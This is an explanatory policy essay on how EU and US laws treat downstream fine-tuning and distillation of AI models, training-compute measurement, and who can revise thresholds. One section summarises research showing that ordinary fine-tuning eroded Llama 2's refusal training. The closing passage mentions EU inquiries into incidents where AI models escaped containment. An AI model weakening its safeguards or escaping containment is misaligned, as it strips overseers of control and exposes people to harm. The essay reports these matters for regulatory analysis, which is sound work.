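Parameter counts and compute totals describe a model's original training better than later changes to it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses the term "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies another developer's foundation model, from a hobbyist to a large corporation. Downstream developers can raise the risk by making the model more capable or by weakening its safety features, deliberately or by accident. The danger may be greater if the original model is highly capable or its weights are public.

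### How much a small change can do

*Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi and colleagues, 2023), which Williams and colleagues cite, shows how little training it takes to change a model's behavior. Meta had trained the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests. The researchers fine-tuned it on about 52,000 ordinary instructions and answers, then gave it 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the replies. The share of requests that drew a fully harmful answer rose from 0.3 percent to 16.1 percent, although the fine-tuning was not intended to have that effect.

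The parameter count did not change. If the examples averaged 200 tokens, one pass over them came to about 10 million tokens, or 0.0005 percent of the 2 trillion that Meta had used. The experiment shows that safety training can lose its effect after an amount of compute too small to register under any threshold. It does not show that the resulting model was dangerous, because a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 contained little information that would help anyone build a weapon.

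Distillation can also change a model's capabilities. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to help produce about 800,000 training examples, then fine-tuned six smaller open models on them. The fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B solved 50.4 percent of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American high-school students. R1 solved 79.8 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 9.3 percent.

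Even if the examples averaged 10,000 tokens and DeepSeek went through them three times, the extra training would add only about 0.2 percent to the compute Meta used on Llama 3.1 8B. The student therefore gained much of its teacher's mathematical ability while staying below 10 billion parameters and far below 10^25 FLOP.

### The EU's one-third rule

The AI Act recognizes that modifying a general-purpose model can produce a new one, but it does not specify when the modifier becomes responsible for the result. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The "indicative criterion" for such a difference is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

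The Commission chose a fraction instead of a fixed amount because training on a given quantity of data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. For a dense model of any size, a third of the compute means about a third as many tokens as the original training used. For Llama 3.1 8B, that would be 5 trillion tokens, compared with roughly 10 million in Qi and colleagues' experiment. The Commission concedes that few current modifications may meet the criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking".

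If the modifier does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it does not. This in effect assumes that the original model only just reached the threshold, so the rule can be much stricter than normal when the original developer does not disclose the compute. For an original model that took 7 × 10^23 FLOP, the substitute is about 5 percent of that amount instead of the normal 33 percent.

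A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification and the new training data. If the original model was in the systemic-risk tier, the modified model is presumed to belong there too, and the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce risk. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not reasonably foresee how so large a modification would change the risk. This implies that the original provider should be able to foresee the effects of smaller modifications, which is a lot to expect when anyone can download the weights.

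The guidelines leave some room to treat a small but dangerous modification as significant, because the one-third threshold is only indicative. The European Commission's *General FAQ* leaves less room, stating that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A company that relied on the FAQ would not check whether its fine-tuning had weakened the model's safeguards.

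Under the guidelines, a distilled model's training compute includes the student's own training but not the compute used to train its "parent" model. To determine whether a model reaches 10^25 FLOP, the provider must also count the operations a teacher performed to generate training data that is not publicly accessible, including discarded examples. Below the systemic-risk tier, the provider counts only operations that directly contribute to updating the student's parameters, and neither calculation takes the teacher's abilities into account.

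### SB 1047 and the cost of fine-tuning

California tried a fractional threshold before the EU did. Under the June 2024 version of SB 1047, a fine-tuned model no longer counted as a derivative of the original if the fine-tuning took more than 25 percent of the original compute. Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, welcomed this as a fix for the bill's biggest problem, which was that a developer who released weights might have been liable for unrelated models that others built on them. He thought a company that had done most of the work should still bear the consequences of lighter fine-tuning. The June text also required developers to give fine-tuners enough information to work out whether they had passed 25 percent. The EU's substitute figures come with no such requirement.

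The legislature then replaced the fraction with a fixed amount. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a version that covered any model made by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model. The final bill covered such a model only if the fine-tuning also cost more than $10 million. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $21 million, so the cost test would have made no difference at first.

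The fixed amount suited models just above the bill's main threshold of 10^26 operations, where it equaled about 30 percent of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, it would have been only 3 percent. As original training runs grew, fine-tuning with a smaller share of the original compute would have made the fine-tuner responsible.

Below the fine-tuning threshold, the bill meant to leave responsibility with the original developer. Mowshowitz summarized it that way in his guide, writing that the original developer answered for fine-tunes costing less than $10 million. The California Legislature's final text does not quite achieve this. It defines a "covered model derivative" to include a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Read literally, the clause leaves out cheaper fine-tuning altogether:

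| Fine-tuning of a covered model (2024 price) | Status under the final text |
|---|---|
| At least 3 × 10^25 operations, about $21 million or more | New covered model; the fine-tuner is its developer |
| Between $10 million and about $21 million | Derivative; the original developer keeps its duties |
| $10 million or less | Neither, on a literal reading |

This looks like a drafting mistake, because the same definition includes unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. A court might have interpreted the definition to include the cheaper fine-tunes anyway. The mistake would have mattered because nearly all fine-tuning falls in the bottom row.

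SB 1047 also required a developer's safety protocol to describe in detail how its tests assessed the risks of future "post-training modifications", a term that included removing safeguards and giving the model new tools. This duty applied regardless of how much compute a later fine-tuner might use.

### Adding later training to the total

SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets a single threshold of 10^26 operations for the original training run combined with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses 2 × 10^25 more for reinforcement learning, the result is a frontier model.

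The answer changes if a different company does the later training. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold for the model in question. In the example, neither company would meet that definition. A company that fine-tuned somebody else's frontier model wouldn't meet it either, unless it used more than 10^26 operations of its own.

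Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's summary of New York's nearly identical definition, advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether the law covers them. That is sensible advice for clients, but under the law's wording very few such companies would have anything to report.

Out of Control's *More on SB 53* makes a different complaint, that the bill appears to hold the original developer responsible for other people's modifications. It proposes adding a sentence stating that changes by unaffiliated third parties create no new duties. The enacted law does not contain that sentence, but it requires a new transparency report when a frontier developer deploys a substantially modified version, which most naturally means a version the developer itself releases.

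H.R. 8094, the federal transparency bill, also counts later training by "the entity", but it differs in whom it covers. It applies to anyone who provides services from a model that meets one of its four tests, so it could cover a company that fine-tuned another developer's 10^26-operation model. The company could argue that the bill mentions only compute "used by the entity", but the word "including" before that phrase suggests that other compute may count too.

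Under the bill, if one covered model is "derived from or built upon" another, its provider must link to the original's disclosures and comply with the rules for any significant change, retraining or adaptation. The link is enough for the unchanged parts only if the original model complies.

### New York's distillation clause

An early version of New York's RAISE Act, *A. 6453*, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or one produced by "applying knowledge distillation" to such a model. The distilled model had to be smaller than the original and have similar or equivalent capabilities. The clause did not cover models distilled from a distilled model.

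The distillation clause would have placed few duties on small companies, because most duties fell on a "large developer", which had to have spent more than $5 million in compute on one frontier model and more than $100 million on frontier models in all. The clause therefore mattered mainly for the small models that leading companies distill from their own large ones. It would not have covered DeepSeek's version of Llama, which was distilled from R1. No estimate of R1's training compute comes near 10^26 operations, so R1 would not have counted as a frontier model.

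The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 was narrower. According to a client alert on JD Supra, it covered a distilled model only if the compute cost exceeded $5 million. At Heim and Koessler's price, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, enough to train an 8-billion-parameter student on roughly 150 trillion tokens. No realistic student of that size would have been covered unless the cost of running or training the teacher also counted.

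New York's enacted law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has no distillation clause. The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the earlier article and substituted California's definition, and Hochul signed the amended act on March 27, 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that the final version leaves out distilled models. A distilled model therefore counts as a frontier model only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

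### Vermont's "substantial modification"

Under H.341, a Vermont bill that died in 2026, anyone who "substantially modifies" a system would have counted as a developer. The bill defined a substantial modification by its effect rather than by the compute it took, as a new version, release or update that "materially changes its functionality or performance, including the results of retraining or fine tuning".

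The placement of "including" leaves some doubt about whether all fine-tuning counts. The better reading is that fine-tuning counts only if it materially changes the system, but most companies fine-tune a model because they want it to perform differently. A company that already used the system could also lose a protection by becoming a developer, because the bill protected deployers who followed the developer's instructions only if they were not developers themselves.

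### One fine-tuned model under each text

Suppose a company downloads an open 8-billion-parameter model that took 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train. It fine-tunes the model using 7 × 10^21 FLOP, 1 percent of the original training compute, and sells the result as a customer-service chatbot in the EU and the United States. The company has $80 million in annual revenue and 200,000 monthly users, and is too large to count as a small business in Vermont. The model has no dangerous abilities.

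One percent allows a lot of fine-tuning, about 146 billion tokens, but costs only about $5,000 at Heim and Koessler's price.

In the EU, the company does not become a provider of the model, because its modification used far less than one-third of the original compute and less than the substitute figure of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. It may have separate duties for the chatbot as an AI system. The original developer remains the provider of the original model, with any exemptions it qualifies for through its open license.

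SB 1047 would have imposed no duties on anyone, because its fine-tuning clause applied only to models that started as covered models. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the combined total is about 7.1 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold. H.R. 8094 would not cover the company either, since its model meets none of the four tests. The original developer might have duties under that bill if people downloaded its model more than 10 million times a month, unless the model counted as "fully open-source".

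Only H.341 would have covered the company. The company's chatbot is a generative system, so the 10-billion-parameter threshold would not have mattered. The company would have had to file an assessment as a deployer. If the fine-tuning materially changed the model, the company would also have had to test it and disclose its risks as a developer.

### The same model with a frontier teacher

Now suppose the company uses the same open model and the same compute, but trains on answers generated by another company's frontier model. That teacher model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and its developer has billions in revenue. The table shows who has duties in each case.

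| Text | Fine-tuned model | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Original developer, for the original model | Same, plus the teacher's developer for the teacher |
| SB 1047, final text | Nobody | Teacher's developer, for the teacher |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | Nobody | Teacher's developer, for the teacher |
| Early RAISE text (A. 6453) | Nobody | Teacher's developer, for the teacher; the student might be a frontier model, but the company is not a large developer |
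| H.R. 8094 | Nobody, unless the original model meets a test | Teacher's provider, for the teacher; the original's developer if its model meets a test |
| H.341 | The company, and the original developer for its own system | Same, plus the teacher's developer for the teacher |

The company's own position is the same in every row. Changing the teacher adds duties only for the developer of the teacher, which had them anyway. (The Vermont entries assume that the other developers do business there and are not small businesses.)

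If the student learned enough from its teacher to perform at a high level at finding software flaws for attackers, H.R. 8094's capability test could cover the company, whatever the model's size. If the frontier developer had itself made the student, A. 6453 would have required a safety protocol for the student too. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act do not treat such a student as a frontier model, although its developer must still meet both laws' requirements for the teacher.

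### Burdened adapters and missed risks

Williams and colleagues take seriously the arguments both for and against regulating downstream developers. There are so many of these developers, and they vary so much, that regulating all of them would be hard and could stifle innovation, especially at small companies. Downstream developers may also know too little about the original model to judge what they have changed. But one who overrides a model's training to refuse requests about chemical weapons can undo precautions that the law required of the original developer.

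The worked case gives little support to the complaint about burden, except against Vermont's bill. Under that bill, a company that spent $5,000 fine-tuning a model for a customer-service chatbot would have had to meet a federal testing standard. The bill exempted small businesses, but a medium-sized retailer or a hospital could have had the same duties for an equally harmless adaptation.

The complaint about missed risks is stronger against the rules that count compute, but lowering their thresholds would not fix them. If the Commission cut its threshold from one-third to 1 percent, the rule would cover companies that use a large dataset to teach a model Estonian or tax law, but the fine-tuning in Qi and colleagues' experiment would still be about 2,000 times too small to count. A threshold low enough to include that experiment would include almost everyone who fine-tunes a model. Parameter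 count works even less well, since fine-tuning usually does not change it.

Williams and colleagues would start with the original developers, who are fewer and generally better funded. They expect rules will have to make these developers reduce the risks of later modification, for example by adding safeguards or limiting what others can change. SB 1047 included such a rule, requiring developers to test for the effects of modification. SB 53 has no equivalent among the required contents of a safety framework. Such duties have limits, because developers cannot predict every modification and may restrict harmless ones if they fear blame.

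For the remaining cases, Williams and colleagues suggest being ready to regulate downstream developers who can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. These developers might have to test for new dangerous abilities or report incidents. Vermont's criterion, which is based on what a modification changed, is better suited to identifying them than a share of compute, provided that it covers only changes to dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them. A company that adapted a chatbot to answer questions about deliveries would then have few obligations.

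This approach would still miss a distilled model whose teacher and starting model both fell below the thresholds, unless the law also had a capability test. In SB 53's findings, California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

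## Who can measure the number and who can change it

A size threshold works only if developers and regulators can tell whether a model exceeds it, and it stays useful only if someone can change it as models change. Parameter count is easier to measure than training compute. Compute thresholds are easier to update, but only because legislators have chosen to make them easier to update.

### Who knows each number, and when

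Who knows each number depends on how far development has got and on whether the developer publishes the weights.

| Number | Before training | After release, weights published | After release, weights kept private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | The developer knows it from the design | Anyone can count it exactly | Usually secret |
| Training compute | The developer has an estimate | Outsiders can calculate it if they know the token count or chip-hours | Outsiders can only estimate it |

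A regulator with legal powers is better placed than the public to measure closed models. It could count the stored weights, leaving only questions of definition, such as whether to include embeddings. To estimate training compute, it would have to rely on the developer's training records and some assumptions.

Disclosure rules could help the public learn a model's size, but the American ones do little to reveal parameter counts. The U.S. Congress bill H.R. 8094 uses a parameter floor to define a foundation model, but it would not require developers to disclose the parameter count. It would require, among other things, the compute used to train the model and a broad description of the training data's size, from which readers could estimate the parameter count of a dense model. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists what developers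 must publish about a new frontier model in California, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. The list includes neither parameter count nor training compute. A reader could infer that the model took more than 10^26 operations to train, but not how many more.

### Two ways to calculate training compute

The European Commission's guidelines describe two methods for estimating compute, but providers may use any method that, in their best judgment, is accurate to within 30 percent.

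The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the average share of that speed the chips achieved. One of the Commission's examples is an image generator that took 200,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia A100s. The Commission assumes a peak of 3 × 10^14 operations per second and 50 percent utilization:

200,000 × 3,600 × 3 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP

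The developer reported the hours, but the 50 percent utilization figure is a guess. At 45 percent, the total would be 9.7 × 10^22 FLOP, just below the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models. A provider can measure utilization from its own logs, but an outsider usually has to assume a figure.

The architecture-based method multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. For a large dense language model, this comes down to the familiar six operations per parameter per token. The Commission applies it to a model with 1.54 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens:

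6 × 1.54 × 10^9 × 1.8 × 10^13 ≈ 1.66 × 10^23 FLOP

This method needs no chip records, but it is harder to apply to more complicated designs. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) discuss this problem and the need for standardized methods in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission's research center.

Another of the Commission's examples suggests that the two methods can give very different results, though they ought to agree. A language model with 1 billion parameters took 370,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, which the Commission converts to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, again assuming 50 percent utilization. By the architecture formula, a dense model of that size would need about 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute, three times the largest amount in the other examples. Either the chips ran far below 50 percent utilization, or much of their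 time went to work that the formula leaves out, such as running a teacher model. The difference far exceeds the 30 percent margin, and the guidelines do not explain it.

The margin of error matters near a threshold. A provider that estimated 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could have used 1.04 × 10^25, enough to put the model in the systemic-risk tier. The Commission allows for this uncertainty because providers often have to estimate before training ends, but it expects them to document their method and assumptions. It also counts every operation equally, regardless of numerical precision, so switching to less precise arithmetic, which chips perform faster, does not reduce a developer's total.

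### What goes into the total

The guidelines include more in the compute total used to decide whether a model reaches 10^25 FLOP than in the total used for models below that tier. The table shows how the Commission treats the main items in the broader total.

| Include | Leave out |
|---|---|
| All training that updates the model's parameters | Evaluations and red-teaming that do not improve the model |
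| Generating synthetic (artificial) training data that is not public, including discarded data | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training earlier models whose weights the developer merged or used as a starting point | Training a parent model used for distillation |
| | Exploratory research and failed synthetic-data experiments |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that grade answers |

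The rule on discarded data can matter a great deal. If a developer uses a dense 100-billion-parameter model to generate 10 trillion tokens and keeps 1 trillion, generating all the tokens takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. Training a dense 50-billion-parameter model once on the kept tokens takes 3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a sixth as much.

If the developer put the data online, however, the 2 × 10^24 would drop out of the total. The Commission leaves out public synthetic data because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. That is a good reason to excuse a developer who found the data online, but the wording also excuses the developer who made it. American texts avoid this loophole because they don't mention synthetic data. H.R. 8094 counts the original training run and later modifications, which leaves open whether generating the training data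 is part of the run.

### Checking a developer's figure

A regulator can compare the results of the two methods and ask about any large gap. Erben and colleagues discuss this kind of cross-check, along with whistleblower protections and monitoring of large computing clusters, which could reveal undeclared training runs.

Monitoring clusters is more promising for high thresholds than for low ones. At 40 percent utilization, 10,000 H100s would take about a month to perform 10^25 operations. A data center operator would notice a customer using that many chips. A hundred H100s could perform 10^23 operations in the same time, and a job that size would be much harder to notice.

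Early notice also makes checking easier, because officials can ask a developer to keep the right records. Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify the Commission when they commit resources to pretraining, the main training run. They also want clearer guidance on how certain a developer must be that a model will cross the threshold.

A threshold may still be a poor measure of danger even when the number is measured accurately. Any fixed threshold gives developers a reason to stay below it, and compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out.

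### Who could change each threshold

American export controls on supercomputers show how a numerical definition can become outdated. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts that in the 1990s and early 2000s, the government defined a supercomputer by how many million theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers. Eventually the unit itself became obsolete, so officials needed to change what they measured as well as the limit, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

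The texts compared here give officials very different powers.

| Text | Threshold | Who could change it without a new law |
|---|---|---|
| H.341 (Vermont) | 10 billion parameters | Nobody |
| H.R. 8094 | "Generally" at least 1 billion parameters | Nobody |
| H.R. 8094 | 10^26 operations, 10 million monthly users or downloads | The FTC, by regulation |
| SB 1047 | 10^26 operations | A state agency, from 2027 |
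| SB 1047 | $100 million training cost | Nobody, apart from inflation adjustments |
| SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Nobody, but the law requires a yearly review |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 operations | The Commerce Department, upward only |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The European Commission, by delegated act |
| EU guidelines | 10^23 FLOP | The European Commission, by revising the guidelines |

Neither bill with a parameter threshold lets officials change it. This matters less for H.R. 8094, which sets a low floor, than for Vermont's bill, which set a much higher one that only the legislature could have corrected.

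H.R. 8094's updating clause also contains what looks like a leftover from the 2023 bill. It lets the FTC update "the number of monthly output instances" in the first of the bill's four tests. That test now concerns capability and has no number in it, so the FTC could not use the clause to adjust how capable a model has to be.

SB 1047 would have had the Government Operations Agency set new compute figures for both original training and fine-tuning. If the agency had not acted by January 1, 2027, the original figures would have stayed in force until it did. The agency could have changed the numbers but not the kind of test, so if compute stopped being informative, California would have had the same problem as under the old supercomputer rules.

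According to ZwillGen, SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers, partly to keep them in line with federal and international usage. The review can cover whether to replace compute altogether, which is beyond the power of an agency that can only adjust a number. But any change would still need a vote of the legislature.

The European Commission has the most freedom to change its thresholds. Under Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act, it must amend the systemic-risk threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and supplement the benchmarks and indicators. It does this through delegated acts, which can change non-essential parts of a law but are open to objection by the Parliament or the Council. The 10^23 figure is easier to change because it is in the Commission's own guidelines, which the Commission can amend or withdraw whenever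 experience or new technology makes that necessary.

### Legal limits on American agencies

Even when Congress lets a federal agency update a threshold, the agency usually has to publish its proposal, take public comments, respond to them and then wait 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* estimates that it takes several months to several years to get from the start of this process to a final rule. A White House office also reviews economically significant rules, which typically adds several months. If the training compute of leading models keeps growing four- or fivefold a year, it could grow 16- to 25-fold during a two-year rulemaking, leaving the new threshold out of date when it takes effect.

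An agency can speed up rulemaking by skipping some steps for "good cause", as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on selling AI chips to China. Congress can also shorten the comment period or set a deadline. Both options give companies and the public less time to point out mistakes.

The agency also has to show that Congress gave it the power to make the change. Until 2024, a doctrine called *Chevron* deference required federal courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and courts now follow an agency's reading only as far as it persuades them.

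The paper illustrates the difference with electric motors. A federal law on energy efficiency covered "small electric motors", and in 2010 the Department of Energy defined these as motors from 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor of more than 1 horsepower was not small. The court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department. Today, a court would probably decide for itself which definition fit the statute better, unless it found that Congress had given the department the power to define the term.

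The FTC's power over H.R. 8094's compute threshold is fairly secure because the bill grants it explicitly. The bill doesn't explicitly grant the same power over the parameter floor. If the FTC decided that a model with 900 million parameters "generally contains" a billion, a developer could challenge that reading in court, and the court would not have to defer to the agency's interpretation.

Two other doctrines limit how much Congress can delegate. Under the nondelegation doctrine, a statute must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Courts have accepted very vague principles, but some commentators expect the test to become stricter. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both in 1935. The major questions doctrine, which the Court first named in 2022, requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic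 or political significance.

The second of these could matter most if compute stops being a useful measure. The paper imagines a licensing law that lets the Commerce Department set the technical conditions for frontier models. The department uses compute for ten years, until somebody invents a type of AI that becomes highly capable with little training. It then adds a capability test, and companies argue in court that Congress never clearly authorized such an expansion. A skeptical judge might agree, even though the law told the department to keep its conditions up to date. Congress could reduce this risk by stating that the agency may replace compute with capability or another measure. (These are limits on federal agencies. A California or Vermont agency would answer to its own state's administrative law.)

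### The dispute over 10^25

The European Commission has clear authority to change its threshold, and member states and advisers have been asking it to do so since at least 2025. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, and wanted providers to have a way to rebut their classification. The AI Act already lets providers contest it, so the experts presumably wanted something easier to use. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025 and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify digital rules.

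Some companies and their advisers wanted to keep compute as a measure. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, supported it for the time being as imperfect but practical, since developers have to track it anyway to calculate their energy use. The paper also asked for an optional alternative based on capabilities, but conceded that benchmarks were not yet reliable enough to use alone.

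The AI Act leaves open whether the threshold should rise or fall. Article 51(3) lists "algorithmic improvements" and "increased hardware efficiency" as reasons to revise it. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which supports lowering the threshold. More efficient hardware makes large training runs cheaper and more common, so the threshold may need to rise if the tier is supposed to stay small. The European Commission wants the threshold to keep singling out the most advanced models, which favors raising it.

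Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would also shift the burden of proof from some providers to the Commission. The provider of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP now has to make the case for leaving the upper tier. Under the higher threshold, the Commission would have to make the case for including the model. That would be a lot of work for its small model-evaluation unit, which has 36 people according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). But if the threshold stays at 10^25, the same people will have more notices and objections to read as more models pass it.

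In February 2026, the Commission seemed ready to review the compute threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note listed the review among the year's priorities and lowered the priority of work on the other criteria for systemic risk. In April, however, Bertuzzi wrote that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to. He described the issue as an early test of whether the rules could keep up with the market and still be predictable for companies.

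The first substantive amendment to the AI Act did not change the threshold. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* explains that the amendment, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed many duties for high-risk systems but kept those for general-purpose models on schedule. The Commission's official text of Article 51, consolidated to that date, still sets the threshold at 10^25.

Enforcement therefore began on August 2 with the original number. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models itself, require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a lawyer whose firm represents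 such providers. (Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, but that was a Saturday, and Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had the Commission using its powers earlier that week or on an unspecified day of it.)

The Commission sent the requests to more than 30 companies, as it confirmed in Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen later said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about 10 companies with the most advanced models had received safety questions, and about 20 had received questions about copyright and training data. The threshold already affects this work because, as Mätzler reports, providers of systemic-risk models had to answer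 additional questions. Dozens of models are above 10^25, but the Commission sent its safety questions to only about 10 companies, so it can concentrate on the leading developers without changing the threshold.

An independent scientific panel can alert the European Commission to risky models below the threshold. Its members took up their posts only in June 2026, ten months after the duties for systemic-risk models began. Since October they have helped write questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models escaped containment. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, an account of the November 23 meeting, lists evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control as the panel's first areas of work. It does not mention a new compute threshold or the designation of any model, and the Commission does not appear to have announced either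 by early December 2026.
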